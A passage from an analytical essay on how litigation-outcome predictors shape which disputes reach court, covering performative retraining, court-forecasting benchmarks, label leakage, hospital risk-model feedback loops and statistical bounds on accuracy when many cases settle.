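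Other work has made the framework more realistic. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023), the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits litigation better because litigants see the predicted probability but not the parameters. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, drops the requirement that the model's influence be small. If part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model, retraining with a suitable penalty on large predictions still converges, to a limit proportional to that part.

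### Retraining on decided cases

In an invented example, courts would rule for the plaintiff in 500 of 1,000 similar disputes each year if they decided them all, so the true win rate is 50%. A vendor publishes one forecast for all the disputes and replaces it each year with the plaintiff win rate in that year's decided cases. The first forecast is 50%, based on a year in which courts decided every dispute.

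Insurers know which claims are sound. They fight all the unsound ones and offer to settle the sound ones for an amount based on the published forecast. The higher the forecast, the more plaintiffs with sound claims hold out for more and go to court instead of settling. Suppose that, as a result, the win rate among decided cases is always 0.20 plus 0.4 times the last published forecast.

| Year | Published forecast | Sound claims decided | Unsound claims decided | Plaintiff win rate in decided cases |
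|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 333 | 500 | 40% |
| 2 | 40% | 281 | 500 | 36% |
| 3 | 36% | 262 | 500 | 34.4% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 255 | 500 | 33.8% |
| Eventually | 33.3% | 250 | 500 | 33.3% |

The stable forecast p satisfies p = 0.20 + 0.4p, which gives p = 0.20/0.6, or one third. For squared error, β and γ are both 2, so Perdomo and colleagues' condition requires ε to be less than 1. Here ε is 0.4, so the condition holds and each retraining leaves 40% of the remaining distance to 33.3%. The forecast starts 16.7 points above the stable value, and the distance falls to 6.7 points, then 2.7, then 1.1.

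The tool was exactly right about the 1,000 disputes in its first year and has become less accurate every year since. To the vendor, it appears to have started 10 points too high and steadily improved. Once the tool is stable, its predictions match every new set of verdicts but are 17 points too low for disputes in general. A plaintiff with an average claim who relies on it will settle for too little.

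Optimising the score on decided cases would move the forecast even further from the true one. Under the invented rule, the average squared error on decided cases is 0.20 plus 0.2 times the square of the forecast. The true forecast of 50% scores 0.25, the stable forecast scores 0.22, and a forecast of 0% scores 0.20, the lowest possible error. Publishing 0% would persuade even more plaintiffs with sound claims to settle, leaving courts with mostly unsound claims, which are easy to predict. A vendor that chose among versions of its tool by their scores after release could move its forecasts in this direction without intending to.

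*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) studies a forecaster who repeatedly estimates the probability of one yes-or-no event. Compared with ignoring performative risk, trying to minimise it changes both the predictions the forecaster publishes and how often the event happens. Both effects compound over repeated releases.

### Why stability is no proof of accuracy

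A stable model fits the data it helped to produce, but those data may not represent the disputes anyone wants to know about. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because "what we hear doesn't challenge our beliefs".

In the example, the true win rate across all claims can't be worked out from the win rates in decided cases alone. Suppose courts would uphold 700 of the 1,000 claims, and enough of those 700 settled to produce the same win rates in decided cases. The forecasts would again run 50%, 40%, 36%, 34.4% and converge to 33.3%, but the final error would be 37 percentage points instead of 17.

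Perfect calibration is a weak guarantee when forecasts affect the data. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a forecaster can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, however people respond to them, which answers Morgenstern's objection. But Perdomo also proves that these predictions can explain none of the variation in outcomes and can even have the highest performative risk of all the models compared.

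Similarly, a tool that gives every plaintiff a 50% chance of winning could appear well calibrated in court, even though it can't tell a strong claim from a hopeless one. If the parties recognise the clear cases themselves and settle them, judges decide only the close ones. Plaintiffs then win half of those cases, which matches the forecast.

Hardt shows that a vendor can measure the strength of the feedback from three forecasts in a row, if nothing else is changing. In the example, the forecast fell by 10 points and then by 4, and 4 divided by 10 gives the 0.4 in the rule. The vendor could then work out the constant of 20% and go straight to the stable forecast of 33.3%.

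Learning that the feedback exists shows that the rulings are no longer independent of the tool, but it doesn't reveal the true rate. In Hardt's model, the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the forecast is a real property of the thing being predicted, such as the quality of a video. Here the corresponding 20% is only the win rate that courts would see if the vendor published a forecast of 0%. A vendor who mistook it for the real strength of the claims would be off by 30 percentage points.

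### Where litigation departs from the standard framework

Most of the theory concerns forecasts that change an outcome or a person's features. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses Michael Kim and Juan Perdomo's term "outcome performativity" for forecasts that change what happens to the individual. A forecast that leads to a settlement, however, only prevents the outcome from being observed. The standard framework assumes that the modeller can eventually observe every outcome in D(θ), which is true for an outcome predictor only if D(θ) means the decided cases. Under that definition, the theorems still hold, but they describe accuracy on decided cases, not in the target population.

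Valdrighi and colleagues address this gap for a lender that sees every applicant's features but learns whether someone repays only if its model approved the loan. The lender assumes that similar people have similar chances of repaying, and uses this to set an upper and a lower limit on each rejected applicant's chance. It then trains the model against the worst case within those limits. In law, suppose courts uphold 60% of claims with three witnesses, and one more witness can't change the chance by more than 5 points. Even if every claim with five witnesses settles, we can infer that courts would have upheld between 50% and 70% of them.

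Valdrighi and colleagues prove that repeated retraining with this method keeps the model within a fixed distance of the one that full data would produce. In a simulation of a lender that retrained 400 times, with 100,000 applicants in each round, their method came closer to the full-data model than the alternatives they tried. A model that reused data from earlier rounds performed almost exactly the same as one trained only on the latest accepted applicants.

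The method depends on knowing how quickly the chance of repayment can change between similar applicants, and a lender can't learn this from accepted applicants alone. The main tests assumed the lender knew it. In another test, the researchers estimated it from a small group of applicants accepted at random, which isn't possible in litigation.

The lender in this model also makes all the decisions itself, by approving everyone above a fixed score. A lawsuit has two opposing sides, which may use different tools and know facts that neither tool has, so a vendor can't tell from its own scores alone which disputes courts will decide.

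The standard framework also assumes that the distribution map has no memory, so releasing the same model twice must produce the same data. But lawsuits can take years, and the rulings in a vendor's latest training set may come from people who saw several earlier versions of the tool. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe extensions that allow for memory, including work by Gavin Brown and colleagues in which the data depend on past conditions, and work by António Góis and colleagues in which people lose trust in a model after it makes mistakes.

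Many vendors also keep old cases in their training data. If the vendor in the example averaged all its yearly win rates, its forecasts would run 50%, 45%, 42.7% and 41.3%. They would still eventually fall to 33.3%, but much more slowly, which would make the error harder to notice.

Hardt's result also assumes that every type of case that could occur before a model's release can still occur afterwards. A tool that leads lawyers to turn away every claim of a certain type breaks this assumption. The vendor would have no new rulings on such claims, so retraining could not correct its forecasts for them.

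### Fewer rulings, fewer precedents

When a whole type of claim disappears from court, the law on it also stops developing. In *Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity*, Alexander argues that heavy reliance on predictors could make law "endogenous", meaning that its outputs become its inputs. Past rulings shape which claims lawyers accept, and so shape later rulings, as in the earlier example of the tenant with a new argument about rent-setting software. Alexander calls this a kind of "super stare decisis", after the principle that courts follow earlier decisions.

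One of Alexander's examples is sexual harassment law. The American legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon argued that harassment at work was a form of sex discrimination, which a federal statute already banned, and courts came to accept her argument. A tool trained only on earlier rulings would have had no record of such claims succeeding. Alexander values the unusual cases that a predictor treats as noise, because courts need new facts and arguments to revise the law.

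Alexander presents this as an argument about what might happen. The supporting evidence is the earlier research on employment lawyers who moved away from discrimination claims without using software to make that choice. The research shows that lawyers' expectations can shut out good claims, but it doesn't show that predictors make this more common.

As safeguards, Alexander also suggests that developers could give extra weight in training to novel claims that succeeded, lawyers could agree never to reject a client on a forecast alone, and government agencies could bring the kinds of case that private lawyers had dropped. But if novel claims really succeed 15% of the time and the extra weight leads a tool to give them a 30% chance, the tool is badly calibrated, and some clients will spend money on cases they had little chance of winning.

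Stiglitz weighs the same danger against the benefits of predictable law. When people know what courts will do, they can obey the law more easily and settle disputes more cheaply. But if they rely too much on forecasts from past rulings, they will follow the law as it was, which Stiglitz calls over-guidance. Before the US Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), even Thurgood Marshall, one of the lawyers who brought the case, doubted that a majority of the justices was ready to do so. Stiglitz thinks a predictive model would probably have forecast a loss.

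Marshall went ahead anyway, and Stiglitz concludes that prediction is more likely to slow legal change than to stop it. Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose a new argument has a 15% chance of being accepted in any one court, and the courts decide independently. If 20 plaintiffs try it, the chance that at least one court accepts it is 96%. If forecasts discourage all but three of them, the chance falls to 39%.

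Stiglitz adds that most legal change probably comes from ordinary cases in which a court explains why an earlier ruling doesn't apply to slightly different facts. Settlements produce no such explanations. If more cases settled, courts would write fewer opinions, so predictors would have poorer training data and might become less accurate. People would then misjudge their chances more often, more disputes would reach court, and courts would write more opinions again. The decline in opinions might therefore limit itself, though Stiglitz sees no guarantee that it would stop at a healthy level. Nobody has measured this cycle, and Stiglitz offers it only as a possibility.

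Researchers have measured some of the steps separately. Stiglitz cites an experiment by Benjamin Chen and Anthony Niblett in which forecasts of legal outcomes brought people's beliefs closer together, which is the first step towards more settlements. Samuel Issacharoff and Florencia Marotta-Wurgler found that state courts were deciding fewer cases about electronic consumer contracts, which left that area of law less developed. Stiglitz uses their finding in a discussion of arbitration and settlement. It is evidence that law can become less developed when cases leave the courts, but not that predictors cause cases to leave.

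### Can courts spend the time on harder cases?

The main counterargument is that settling easy cases leaves judges more time for difficult ones. Stiglitz counts this among the benefits of prediction. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. acted on similar reasoning when it began telling litigants earlier which judges would hear their case. One of its judges, Harry Edwards, said the court was happy to accommodate anyone who settled as a result, because that would reduce its caseload.

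Later courts would lose hardly any guidance if forecasts led more debtors to settle routine claims by paying or agreeing to a payment plan, because most of the default judgments that English courts issue add nothing to the law. A predictor that both sides trust would also tend to leave courts with the disputes whose forecasts are near 50%, and many of those raise questions that judges ought to answer.

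The argument is weaker for claims that look hopeless under current law. To a predictor, a new legal argument with a 10% chance of success is an easy case, just like a debt claim that the defendant is almost sure to lose. If nobody files such claims, judges can't rule on them, however much time they have. If predictors have the effect the theory suggests, courts might therefore refine existing rules more often and overturn them less often. This is an inference from the models, and Stiglitz gives no data on how judges use the time they save.

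Judges might also start to follow the forecasts. Stiglitz quotes Chief Justice John Roberts, who said in March 2026 that ruling against a confident prediction might take "a great deal of courage". If judges deferred to a forecast, it would change the ruling, as in the standard theory of performative prediction, and the tool's measured accuracy would rise as a result. Stiglitz suggests that courts could limit prediction by naming the judges later or leaving opinions unsigned, which would give predictors less to learn from. Both measures would also make it harder for litigants to estimate their chances, and so harder to settle the routine cases that courts have little need to decide.

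## Court-forecasting benchmarks and hospital risk models

The US Supreme Court is convenient for testing court forecasts. It publishes briefs and oral arguments, and it rules on almost every case it agrees to hear, so settlements remove very few. But the justices choose those cases from thousands of petitions, so a forecaster starts with disputes that litigants, lower courts and the justices have already filtered.

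Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued merits case of the term that began in October 2025. All four models came out before the term began, so they can't have memorised the rulings. The Court issued 56 signed decisions in argued cases that term, with 495 individual votes, by the count in Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*

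Stillwell and Harrington found that the usual metrics overstated the models' skill. Much of the models' accuracy on individual votes reflected the justices' ordinary ideological alignment, not any analysis of the case. For example, a forecaster who knows only which side of a case is the conservative one could always predict that the six conservative justices will vote for it and the three liberals against it. If two conservatives vote with the liberals, the liberal side wins 5–4, and the forecaster has predicted seven of the nine votes correctly (78%) but picked the wrong winner.

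The models also predicted too many rulings split along ideological lines, especially in politically charged cases that the Court resolved on narrow, technical grounds. Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court* reports something similar for the previous term, when a popular AI model was given the briefs and predicted unanimous rulings in 21% of cases, compared with the actual 42%. Newer models are much more capable and may make this mistake less often. Counting votes is still a problematic way to measure accuracy, because any model can score well by learning which justices usually vote together.

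### Cases the justices chose

The standard baseline for Supreme Court forecasts is to always guess that the justices will reverse the lower court. According to *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions* (2017), that guess would have been right in 63% of cases over 35 terms. In the term that began in October 2024, it would have been right in 73%. A forecaster who gets 70% of cases right every term would therefore beat the baseline over the 35 terms but not in the October 2024 term.

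Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman took account of this in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (2016). They compared their model with the constant guess and with two baselines that learn from the Court's past decisions. One baseline has unlimited memory, and the other has limited memory, so it can adjust when the justices start taking a different mix of cases.

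The Supreme Court's high reversal rate reflects which cases the justices take more than how they treat lower courts. In *Case Selection and the Study of Judicial Politics*, Kastellec and Lax (2008) point out that the Court reversed about 60% of the cases it heard over the twentieth century, while federal appeals courts reversed about 30% in their published decisions. They think the most likely reason is that the justices pick cases they want to reverse, while appeals judges hear many routine ones.

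Suppose lower courts decide 1,000 cases, and the justices would disagree with 100 of the results. They agree to hear 40 of those 100, plus 20 of the other 900 because lower courts have given conflicting answers on the same point. They reverse 40 of the 60 cases they hear, or 67%, although they would have reversed only 10% of all 1,000. The 67% is a fair baseline for a case the Court has already accepted, but a losing party who used it to decide whether to petition would be far too optimistic.

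Selection can also distort what a model learns about the law. Kastellec and Lax tested this with a simulation based on search-and-seizure cases from the appeals courts. They took the weight of each fact, such as whether the police searched a home or had a warrant, mostly from a statistical analysis of real Supreme Court rulings. They treated these weights as the Court's true rule and used them to generate an outcome for each of 12,610 cases. Then they drew 300 cases for an imaginary Supreme Court docket, about 120 by a selection strategy and 180 at random, and tried to recover the rule from them. They repeated this 1,000 times for each strategy.

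The extent of a search was almost always found to matter when all 12,610 cases were used, but at most 38% of the time under six of the seven non-random selection strategies. Small samples explain part of this drop, since even random samples of 300 cases often failed to show that the weaker facts mattered. Choosing close cases, as Priest and Klein expect litigants to do, led to fewer errors than choosing anomalous ones, where the usual facts point strongly one way and the ruling goes the other. These results probably understate the errors that selection causes, because more than half of each simulated docket was random.

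This problem seems to have affected a 2003 study by David Klein and Robert Hume. They used Supreme Court decisions to predict how the justices would have ruled in cases decided by the appeals courts, and counted an appeals court's decision as disobedient if it went the other way. By this measure, 21% of the decisions were disobedient. Kastellec and Lax looked more closely at the disobedient decisions and found that 42% of them also went against the judges' own ideological leanings. For instance, liberal panels had supposedly defied the Supreme Court to uphold a police search.

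Judges have no obvious reason to do that. Kastellec and Lax mainly blame the method, which applied a model built on cases the justices had selected to cases they had not. A vendor does the same when it trains an outcome predictor on rulings and sells it to people whose disputes will mostly end without a ruling.

### Could the forecasts have influenced the docket?

In the Supreme Court tests, the forecasts come after the justices agree to hear a case, so they can't influence that choice. But some forecasts are public while a case is pending. Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge*, run with The Economist, invited people to compete against language models on some of the term's most consequential cases. A party could in theory read such a forecast and settle, but the contest isn't designed to detect settlements that forecasts prompt.

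The people who decide which cases are consequential add a second selection to the contest. Stillwell and Harrington's models were particularly prone to predicting ideological splits in politically prominent cases. The same models could therefore score worse on a test limited to such cases than on the full docket.

Even a test on the full docket leaves out some cases, because the Court occasionally agrees to hear a case and later dismisses it without deciding the question. FantasySCOTUS, a long-running prediction contest, does not count these dismissals. Its players, the human crowd in Stiglitz's comparison, got 76% of 55 cases right in the 2024 term, down from 83% a year earlier, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025). Chance could easily account for this drop, which amounts to about four cases, since the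 margin of error on the 76% is about 11 points either way. The organiser called the term less predictable than some recent ones.

None of these benchmarks measures selection caused by a predictor. To measure it, researchers would have to follow disputes in which the parties saw a forecast, including those that ended without a ruling, and compare them with similar disputes in which nobody saw one. The Mexico City experiment was set up this way, but the researchers used it to study settlements, not the accuracy of the forecasts.

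### Answers hidden in the question

In many studies of courts other than the Supreme Court, the model is given the judgment it is supposed to predict, a more basic flaw that machine-learning researchers call leakage. Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions and concluded that only 12 of them (7%) did. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* reports these figures and adds that accuracy is much lower in the few papers that do forecast.

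*The Law and NLP* (2023), a review of language technology in law, explains that researchers typically take the facts of a case from the court's opinion and predict the judgment from them. But a judge writes the opinion after deciding and selects facts that support the decision, so those facts can reveal the outcome even after researchers delete the verdict. For example, a judge who has ruled against a dismissed worker is likely to write at length about the warnings the worker ignored.

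*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal. The models read a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts. The instructions for writing the summaries were meant to exclude the result, but human experts found clues to it in 289 of the 1,128 test claims.

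The models did better on the claims with clues, but those claims may have been easier for other reasons. So Watson and colleagues trained a simple model on only 200 three-word phrases that seemed to reveal the result, such as "respondents failed to". It outperformed law PhD students specialising in employment law, who had the same summaries and descriptions as the other models. But when Watson and colleagues removed the 200 phrases and trained a new model on what was left, performance hardly fell. They conclude that judgments can still be useful for prediction if researchers check them for leakage first.

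This conclusion is more trustworthy if the 200 phrases include most of the clues. Watson and colleagues had a language model sort 5,000 phrases into explicit leakage, implicit leakage and no leakage, and it flagged 200. A law professor and a PhD candidate then checked ten phrases from each of the model's categories, so they saw 20 of the 200 flagged phrases but only ten of the other 4,800.

The language model agreed with the PhD candidate on 67% of the 30 phrases and with the professor on 53%. Neither figure is an estimate of its accuracy across all 5,000 phrases. The check is especially weak at finding clues the language model missed, because the reviewers saw only ten of the 4,800 unflagged phrases. Even if all ten were harmless, up to a quarter of the unflagged phrases (about 1,200) could still be leakage, at the 95% confidence level. Watson and colleagues answer that their experiments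 need to cover most of the strong clues and can tolerate some wrong flags. That is reasonable, but ten phrases are too few to show that the experiments covered most of the strong clues. The new model may have performed well partly because it still had clues to use.

Leakage can also come from the date of a decision, because the Court may take longer over a case that divides the justices. Katz and colleagues' model used this kind of information. When Stiglitz ran it on the 2024 term, it got 75% of cases right. Restricted to what was known at oral argument, it got 73%, the same as always guessing reversal. The difference is one case out of the term's 56.

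The best protection is to collect forecasts before the decision. Theodore Ruger and colleagues did this for the term that began in October 2002, when they compared a simple algorithm with 83 law professors and appellate lawyers. The algorithm used six facts about each case, such as the type of petitioner and the issue area, and the experts made their predictions before oral argument. The algorithm got 75% of the cases right. The experts' individual predictions were right 59% of the time, or 66% when Ruger and colleagues combined their votes on each case.

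Benchmarks can also use documents that exist before the ruling. *ClassActionPrediction* (Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark of American class actions in which the model reads the plaintiffs' complaint. Medvedeva and colleagues found in 2021 that models for the European Court of Human Rights did worse with documents written before the judgment than with the judgment's summary. Watson and colleagues note that the earlier documents contain fewer clues to the result but may also lack evidence that the judges relied on, and either could cause such a drop.

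Language models may also have seen the ruling in training. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reduces the risk of memorised answers by using 30 European Court of Human Rights cases published from April 2025 onwards. But a model that reads a court's own account of the facts can still find clues to the ruling in it.

These precautions address leakage in what the model reads about each case, but they don't affect selection, meaning which cases are in the test. A tribunal claim that settles before the hearing produces no reasoned judgment, so it isn't among the 13,253 cases. Leakage makes a tool look more accurate than it is, while selection can make it look more or less accurate. If selection lowers a study's measured accuracy, the two errors could roughly cancel, and fixing only the leakage would then make the estimate worse.

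### When a warning prevents what it predicted

Hospitals use risk models to warn staff that a patient may soon deteriorate. Unlike a court, a hospital normally finds out what happened to every patient the model scored. But if the warning leads staff to treat the patient successfully, the forecast looks like a false alarm.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate unless staff intervene. A model flags 150 patients, including 80 of those 100. If staff treat everyone it flags, they prevent deterioration in 60 of those 80.

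| | Staff ignore the flags | Staff treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 40 |
| Share of them the model flagged | 80% | 50% |
| Share of flagged patients who deteriorate | 53% | 13% |
| Model's accuracy | 91% | 85% |
| Accuracy of never predicting deterioration | 90% | 96% |

Both columns show the same model. When staff act on its warnings, 60 fewer patients deteriorate, but the model scores worse on every measure and performs worse than a rule that never warns anyone.

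In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019), Matthew Lenert and colleagues gave an early account of this problem. They argued that the better a model and the treatment it prompts work together, the faster the model will appear to degrade. Retraining on the new data may not help. In the example, a retrained model would learn that only 13% of patients with the warning signs deteriorate, and it might stop flagging them. Lenert and colleagues recommended including treatments in the model so that it can distinguish patients who were never in danger from those whom staff rescued.

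Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated the consequences in 2023, using about 130,000 intensive-care admissions at hospitals in New York and Boston. After one round of retraining, a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, which is the share of survivors it does not flag. A death model built after a kidney-injury model was already in use lost 8% to 15% of its specificity, and when the two ran at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. They had to assume how often staff would follow the models and how well the treatments would work, which hospitals rarely know in advance.

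Legal tools could interfere with each other in a similar way. If plaintiffs' lawyers use one vendor's tool to choose cases, and an insurer later trains its own tool on the resulting rulings, the insurer's training data will reflect those choices even if the insurer has never seen the first tool's forecasts.

Treatment doesn't always explain a risk model's poor score. Hundreds of American hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers tested it at a large academic hospital, it had an AUC of 0.63, missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, and set off alerts in 18% of all hospital stays, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*.

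Successful treatment could in theory produce such a miss rate. Suppose the model flagged 60 of every 100 patients heading for sepsis, and staff prevented 40 of those 60 cases. Of the 60 patients who still developed sepsis, 40, or two thirds, would have had no warning. But poor prediction is the more likely explanation, because preventing two out of every three correctly predicted cases is a lot to expect from an alert, particularly one that goes off so often that staff may start ignoring it.

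Regulators offer little help in telling these explanations apart. According to Okunola's *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, American and European authorities urge hospitals to monitor the models they use but don't specify how to detect a decline in performance. One common approach is to watch for changes in the patients' data or the model's predictions. In the invented example, neither would change when staff began to act on the flags. Tracking outcomes would reveal a change, but a hospital that looked only at the model's accuracy would mistake the better outcomes for a fault in the model.

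### Good scores from harmful forecasts

Conversely, a forecast can harm patients while its score improves. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out exactly when this happens in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. They also found that a model may rank patients less accurately because its use has helped them.

Suppose a hospital treats 200 patients, 100 frail and 100 robust. With the usual treatment, 30 of the frail patients and 60 of the robust ones survive, so a model trained on these records gives them survival chances of 30% and 60%. The hospital could respond to the low forecast in either of two ways:

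| Hospital's response | Frail survivors | Robust survivors | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats everyone as before | 30 | 60 | 0.65 |
| Stops treating frail patients | 10 | 60 | 0.77 |
| Gives frail patients extra care | 50 | 60 | 0.55 |

Stopping treatment causes 20 more deaths but raises the AUC, because the two groups' outcomes are further apart and easier to rank. With extra care, 20 lives are saved and the model looks barely better than chance. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC would therefore prefer to stop treatment.

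A calibration check would reveal the harm at first, because the model predicts that 30% of frail patients will survive and only 10% do. But if the hospital retrains the model, the forecast drops to 10% and matches the results. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the hypothetical example of a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival. The hospital does not offer an artificial lung to anyone below 10%, so the patient dies without one. The death then enters the data for the next version of the model, which predicts even lower survival for such patients.

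The main difference from litigation is that treatment changes the patient's outcome, whereas settlement means the court never rules. After a hospital acts on a warning, it knows what happened to the patient but not what would have happened without the warning. It can therefore score its model on every patient, but the score reflects both the model's skill and the effect of the treatment. A legal vendor can score its tool only on disputes that reached a ruling, though the forecast may not have affected those rulings.

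A falling AUC also has to be interpreted differently in the two settings. In a hospital, it may mean that staff are saving the patients most at risk, which the hospital can check by counting deaths. In litigation, it may only mean that one-sided cases have settled, and no one can tell from the number of settlements whether they were fair. The roofer's insurer in the opening example, for example, settled quickly but paid far too much.

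Some lawsuits follow the hospital pattern, as in the earlier example of lawyers who work harder on cases with good forecasts. Clients with low forecasts then lose more often than they otherwise would, so the predictor appears to have ranked the cases well. This could lead a law firm to rely on the forecasts even more. The problem would remain even if nobody settled.

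## Ways to measure accuracy when many cases are never decided

Any estimate of a tool's accuracy across all disputes needs either an assumption about the undecided ones or new evidence about them.

### Bounds without assumptions

In the earlier example of 1,000 disputes, courts decided 380 before the tool's release, and the tool was right about 291 of them. Its accuracy across all 1,000 was therefore between 29.1%, if it was wrong about all of the other 620, and 91.1%, if it was right about all of them. Economists call these worst-case bounds, and Charles Manski developed the approach from 1989 onwards.

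The gap between the bounds equals the share of disputes that courts didn't decide, here 62 percentage points. After the tool's release, courts decide only 190 disputes and the tool predicts roughly 125 of them correctly, so the bounds widen to 12.5% and 93.5%. A tool that leads people to settle therefore makes its own accuracy harder to establish. Waiting for more rulings doesn't help, because 19,000 rulings in 100,000 disputes would give the same range.

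Bounds can sometimes show which of two tools is more accurate, because the difference in their accuracy depends only on the disputes where they predict different winners. Suppose an old and a new tool disagree about 100 of 1,000 disputes. Courts decide 70 of those, and the new tool is right in 55 and the old one in 15. If the old tool was right about all of the other 30, the new one would still lead by 55 to 45, and if the new tool was right about all 30, it would lead by 85 to 15. The new tool is therefore between 1 and 7 percentage points more accurate across all 1,000 disputes. Two good tools should disagree mostly about close disputes, and if Priest and Klein are right, those are also the disputes that courts are most likely to decide.

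*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* proves more generally that the visible outcomes alone are sometimes enough to rule out that an existing algorithm offers the best available trade-off between accuracy and fairness. One can then build a replacement that is more accurate for each of two groups and no less fair, whatever the hidden outcomes were.

Other comparisons cannot be settled from the visible outcomes. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, imagines one tool that always predicts "yes" and another that always predicts "no". Outcomes are visible for a quarter of cases, and half of those are "yes", so each tool is right on half of the visible cases. Either could still be far more accurate than the other overall, depending on the hidden cases.

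### Limiting how different the undecided cases can be

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, narrow the bounds by limiting how far undecided cases can differ from decided ones with the same recorded features. Let δ(X) be the plaintiff's chance of winning in undecided cases minus the chance in decided ones. Then:

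P(Y = 1 | X) = P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1) + P(D = 0 | X) × δ(X)

In the example of the 100 leaking roofs, homeowners won 70% of the decided claims and would have won 95% of the settled ones, so δ is 25 points. Since 80% of the claims settled, the true rate is 70% + 0.8 × 25 points = 90%. In practice nobody can observe δ, so the analyst has to choose a range for it.

The same method works for accuracy. Suppose an analyst assumes that the tool's accuracy on the 620 undecided disputes is within 10 points of its 77% on the decided ones. Its overall accuracy is then between 70% and 83%, which includes the true figure of 81%. But after the tool's release, people's use of it widens the gap in accuracy between decided and undecided disputes from 7 points to 19, so the assumption no longer holds. The same 10-point limit would now give a range of 57% to 74%, which is too low.

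Mansouri instead limits how much the odds of winning can differ between decided and undecided cases. If the odds differ by at most a factor of two, and plaintiffs win 50% of the decided cases, they would win between 33% and 67% of the others. A factor of two is too small for the roof claims, where the odds of winning were 7 to 3 in the decided claims and 19 to 1 in the settled ones, a factor of about eight. An analyst who allowed for a factor of two would conclude that homeowners should win between 57% and 80% of all the claims, when the true figure is 90%.

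Because the data can't show which limit is right, it can be more useful to calculate how large a difference would overturn a conclusion. Rambachan and colleagues did this with loan applications to a large Australian bank. When they ignored private information, a credit score seemed more accurate for high-income applicants than for low-income ones. They then calculated how different funded and unfunded applications would have to be for that gap to disappear.

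A legal vendor could do the same. To be at least 75% accurate across the 1,000 disputes, the tool must correctly predict at least 459 of the 620 undecided ones, or 74%. The vendor's claim of 75% is false if the tool does more than about 3 points worse on undecided disputes than on decided ones. A buyer who knows the field can judge how likely that is.

Another way to narrow the range is to use a proxy, an outcome that is known for every case and related to the missing one. For example, to estimate whether someone would have defaulted on a mortgage, researchers have used whether that person defaulted on a credit card. The obvious proxy in law is the settlement amount, since a defendant who pays most of a claim presumably expected to lose. But the amount may only reflect the forecast, as it did when the roofer's insurer paid most of the homeowner's claim. An analyst who took that payment as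 a sign of a strong claim would count a bad forecast as a good one. Only settlements reached without the forecast provide independent evidence.

### Reweighting the decided cases

With a stronger assumption, the decided cases give a single figure instead of a range. Let π(X) be the chance that a court decides a dispute with features X, and let n be the number of disputes, decided or not. The estimate is:

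accuracy = (1/n) × the sum, over decided cases, of correct/π(X)

Each decided case is weighted to represent similar disputes that courts did not decide. After the tool's release in the example, courts decide 5% of the clear disputes, so each of those rulings counts 20 times. They decide 40% of the close disputes, so each of those rulings counts two and a half times. The tool is right in 95% of the 30 clear disputes that are decided and 60% of the 160 close ones. After weighting, that gives 570 and 240 correct forecasts, or 810 out of 1,000. The resulting estimate of 81% matches the tool's accuracy across all 1,000 disputes, whereas its accuracy on the decided cases alone is 66%. The weighted estimate is less stable than the unweighted figure, because a different result in one clear case would move it by 2 points.

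This works only if, among disputes with the same recorded features, chance alone determines which ones courts decide. Statisticians call this condition missing at random, and it fails when parties act on private information. In the roof example, exclusion clauses aren't in the data, so all 100 claims look the same to the tool. Courts decide 20 of them, so each ruling counts five times. The 14 wins become 70, and weighting leaves the estimate at 70% instead of raising it to 90%.

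The second condition, overlap, requires every type of dispute to have some chance of a ruling. If insurers settle every claim of a certain type, π is zero and the formula divides by zero. A very small π is almost as bad. In the earlier speeding example, a trusted forecast of 98% left a 0.1% chance of a trial, so each ruling would have to stand for 1,000 disputes. Overlap fails completely in the lending model that Valdrighi and colleagues use, because the lender never funds anyone who scores below the cutoff.

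De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail with selective labels even when there is no private information. They instead fill in missing outcomes where human experts consistently make the same decision. In law, this could mean assuming that plaintiffs would win any type of claim that every insurer pays. But an insurer may pay every $3,000 claim simply because a trial would cost more, so consistent payment is weak evidence of how a court would rule.

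### Selection models

The economist James Heckman published a correction in 1979 that allows for private information. A version for cases that end in a win or a loss has two equations:

a court decides the case if Wγ + u > 0

the plaintiff would win if Xβ + v > 0

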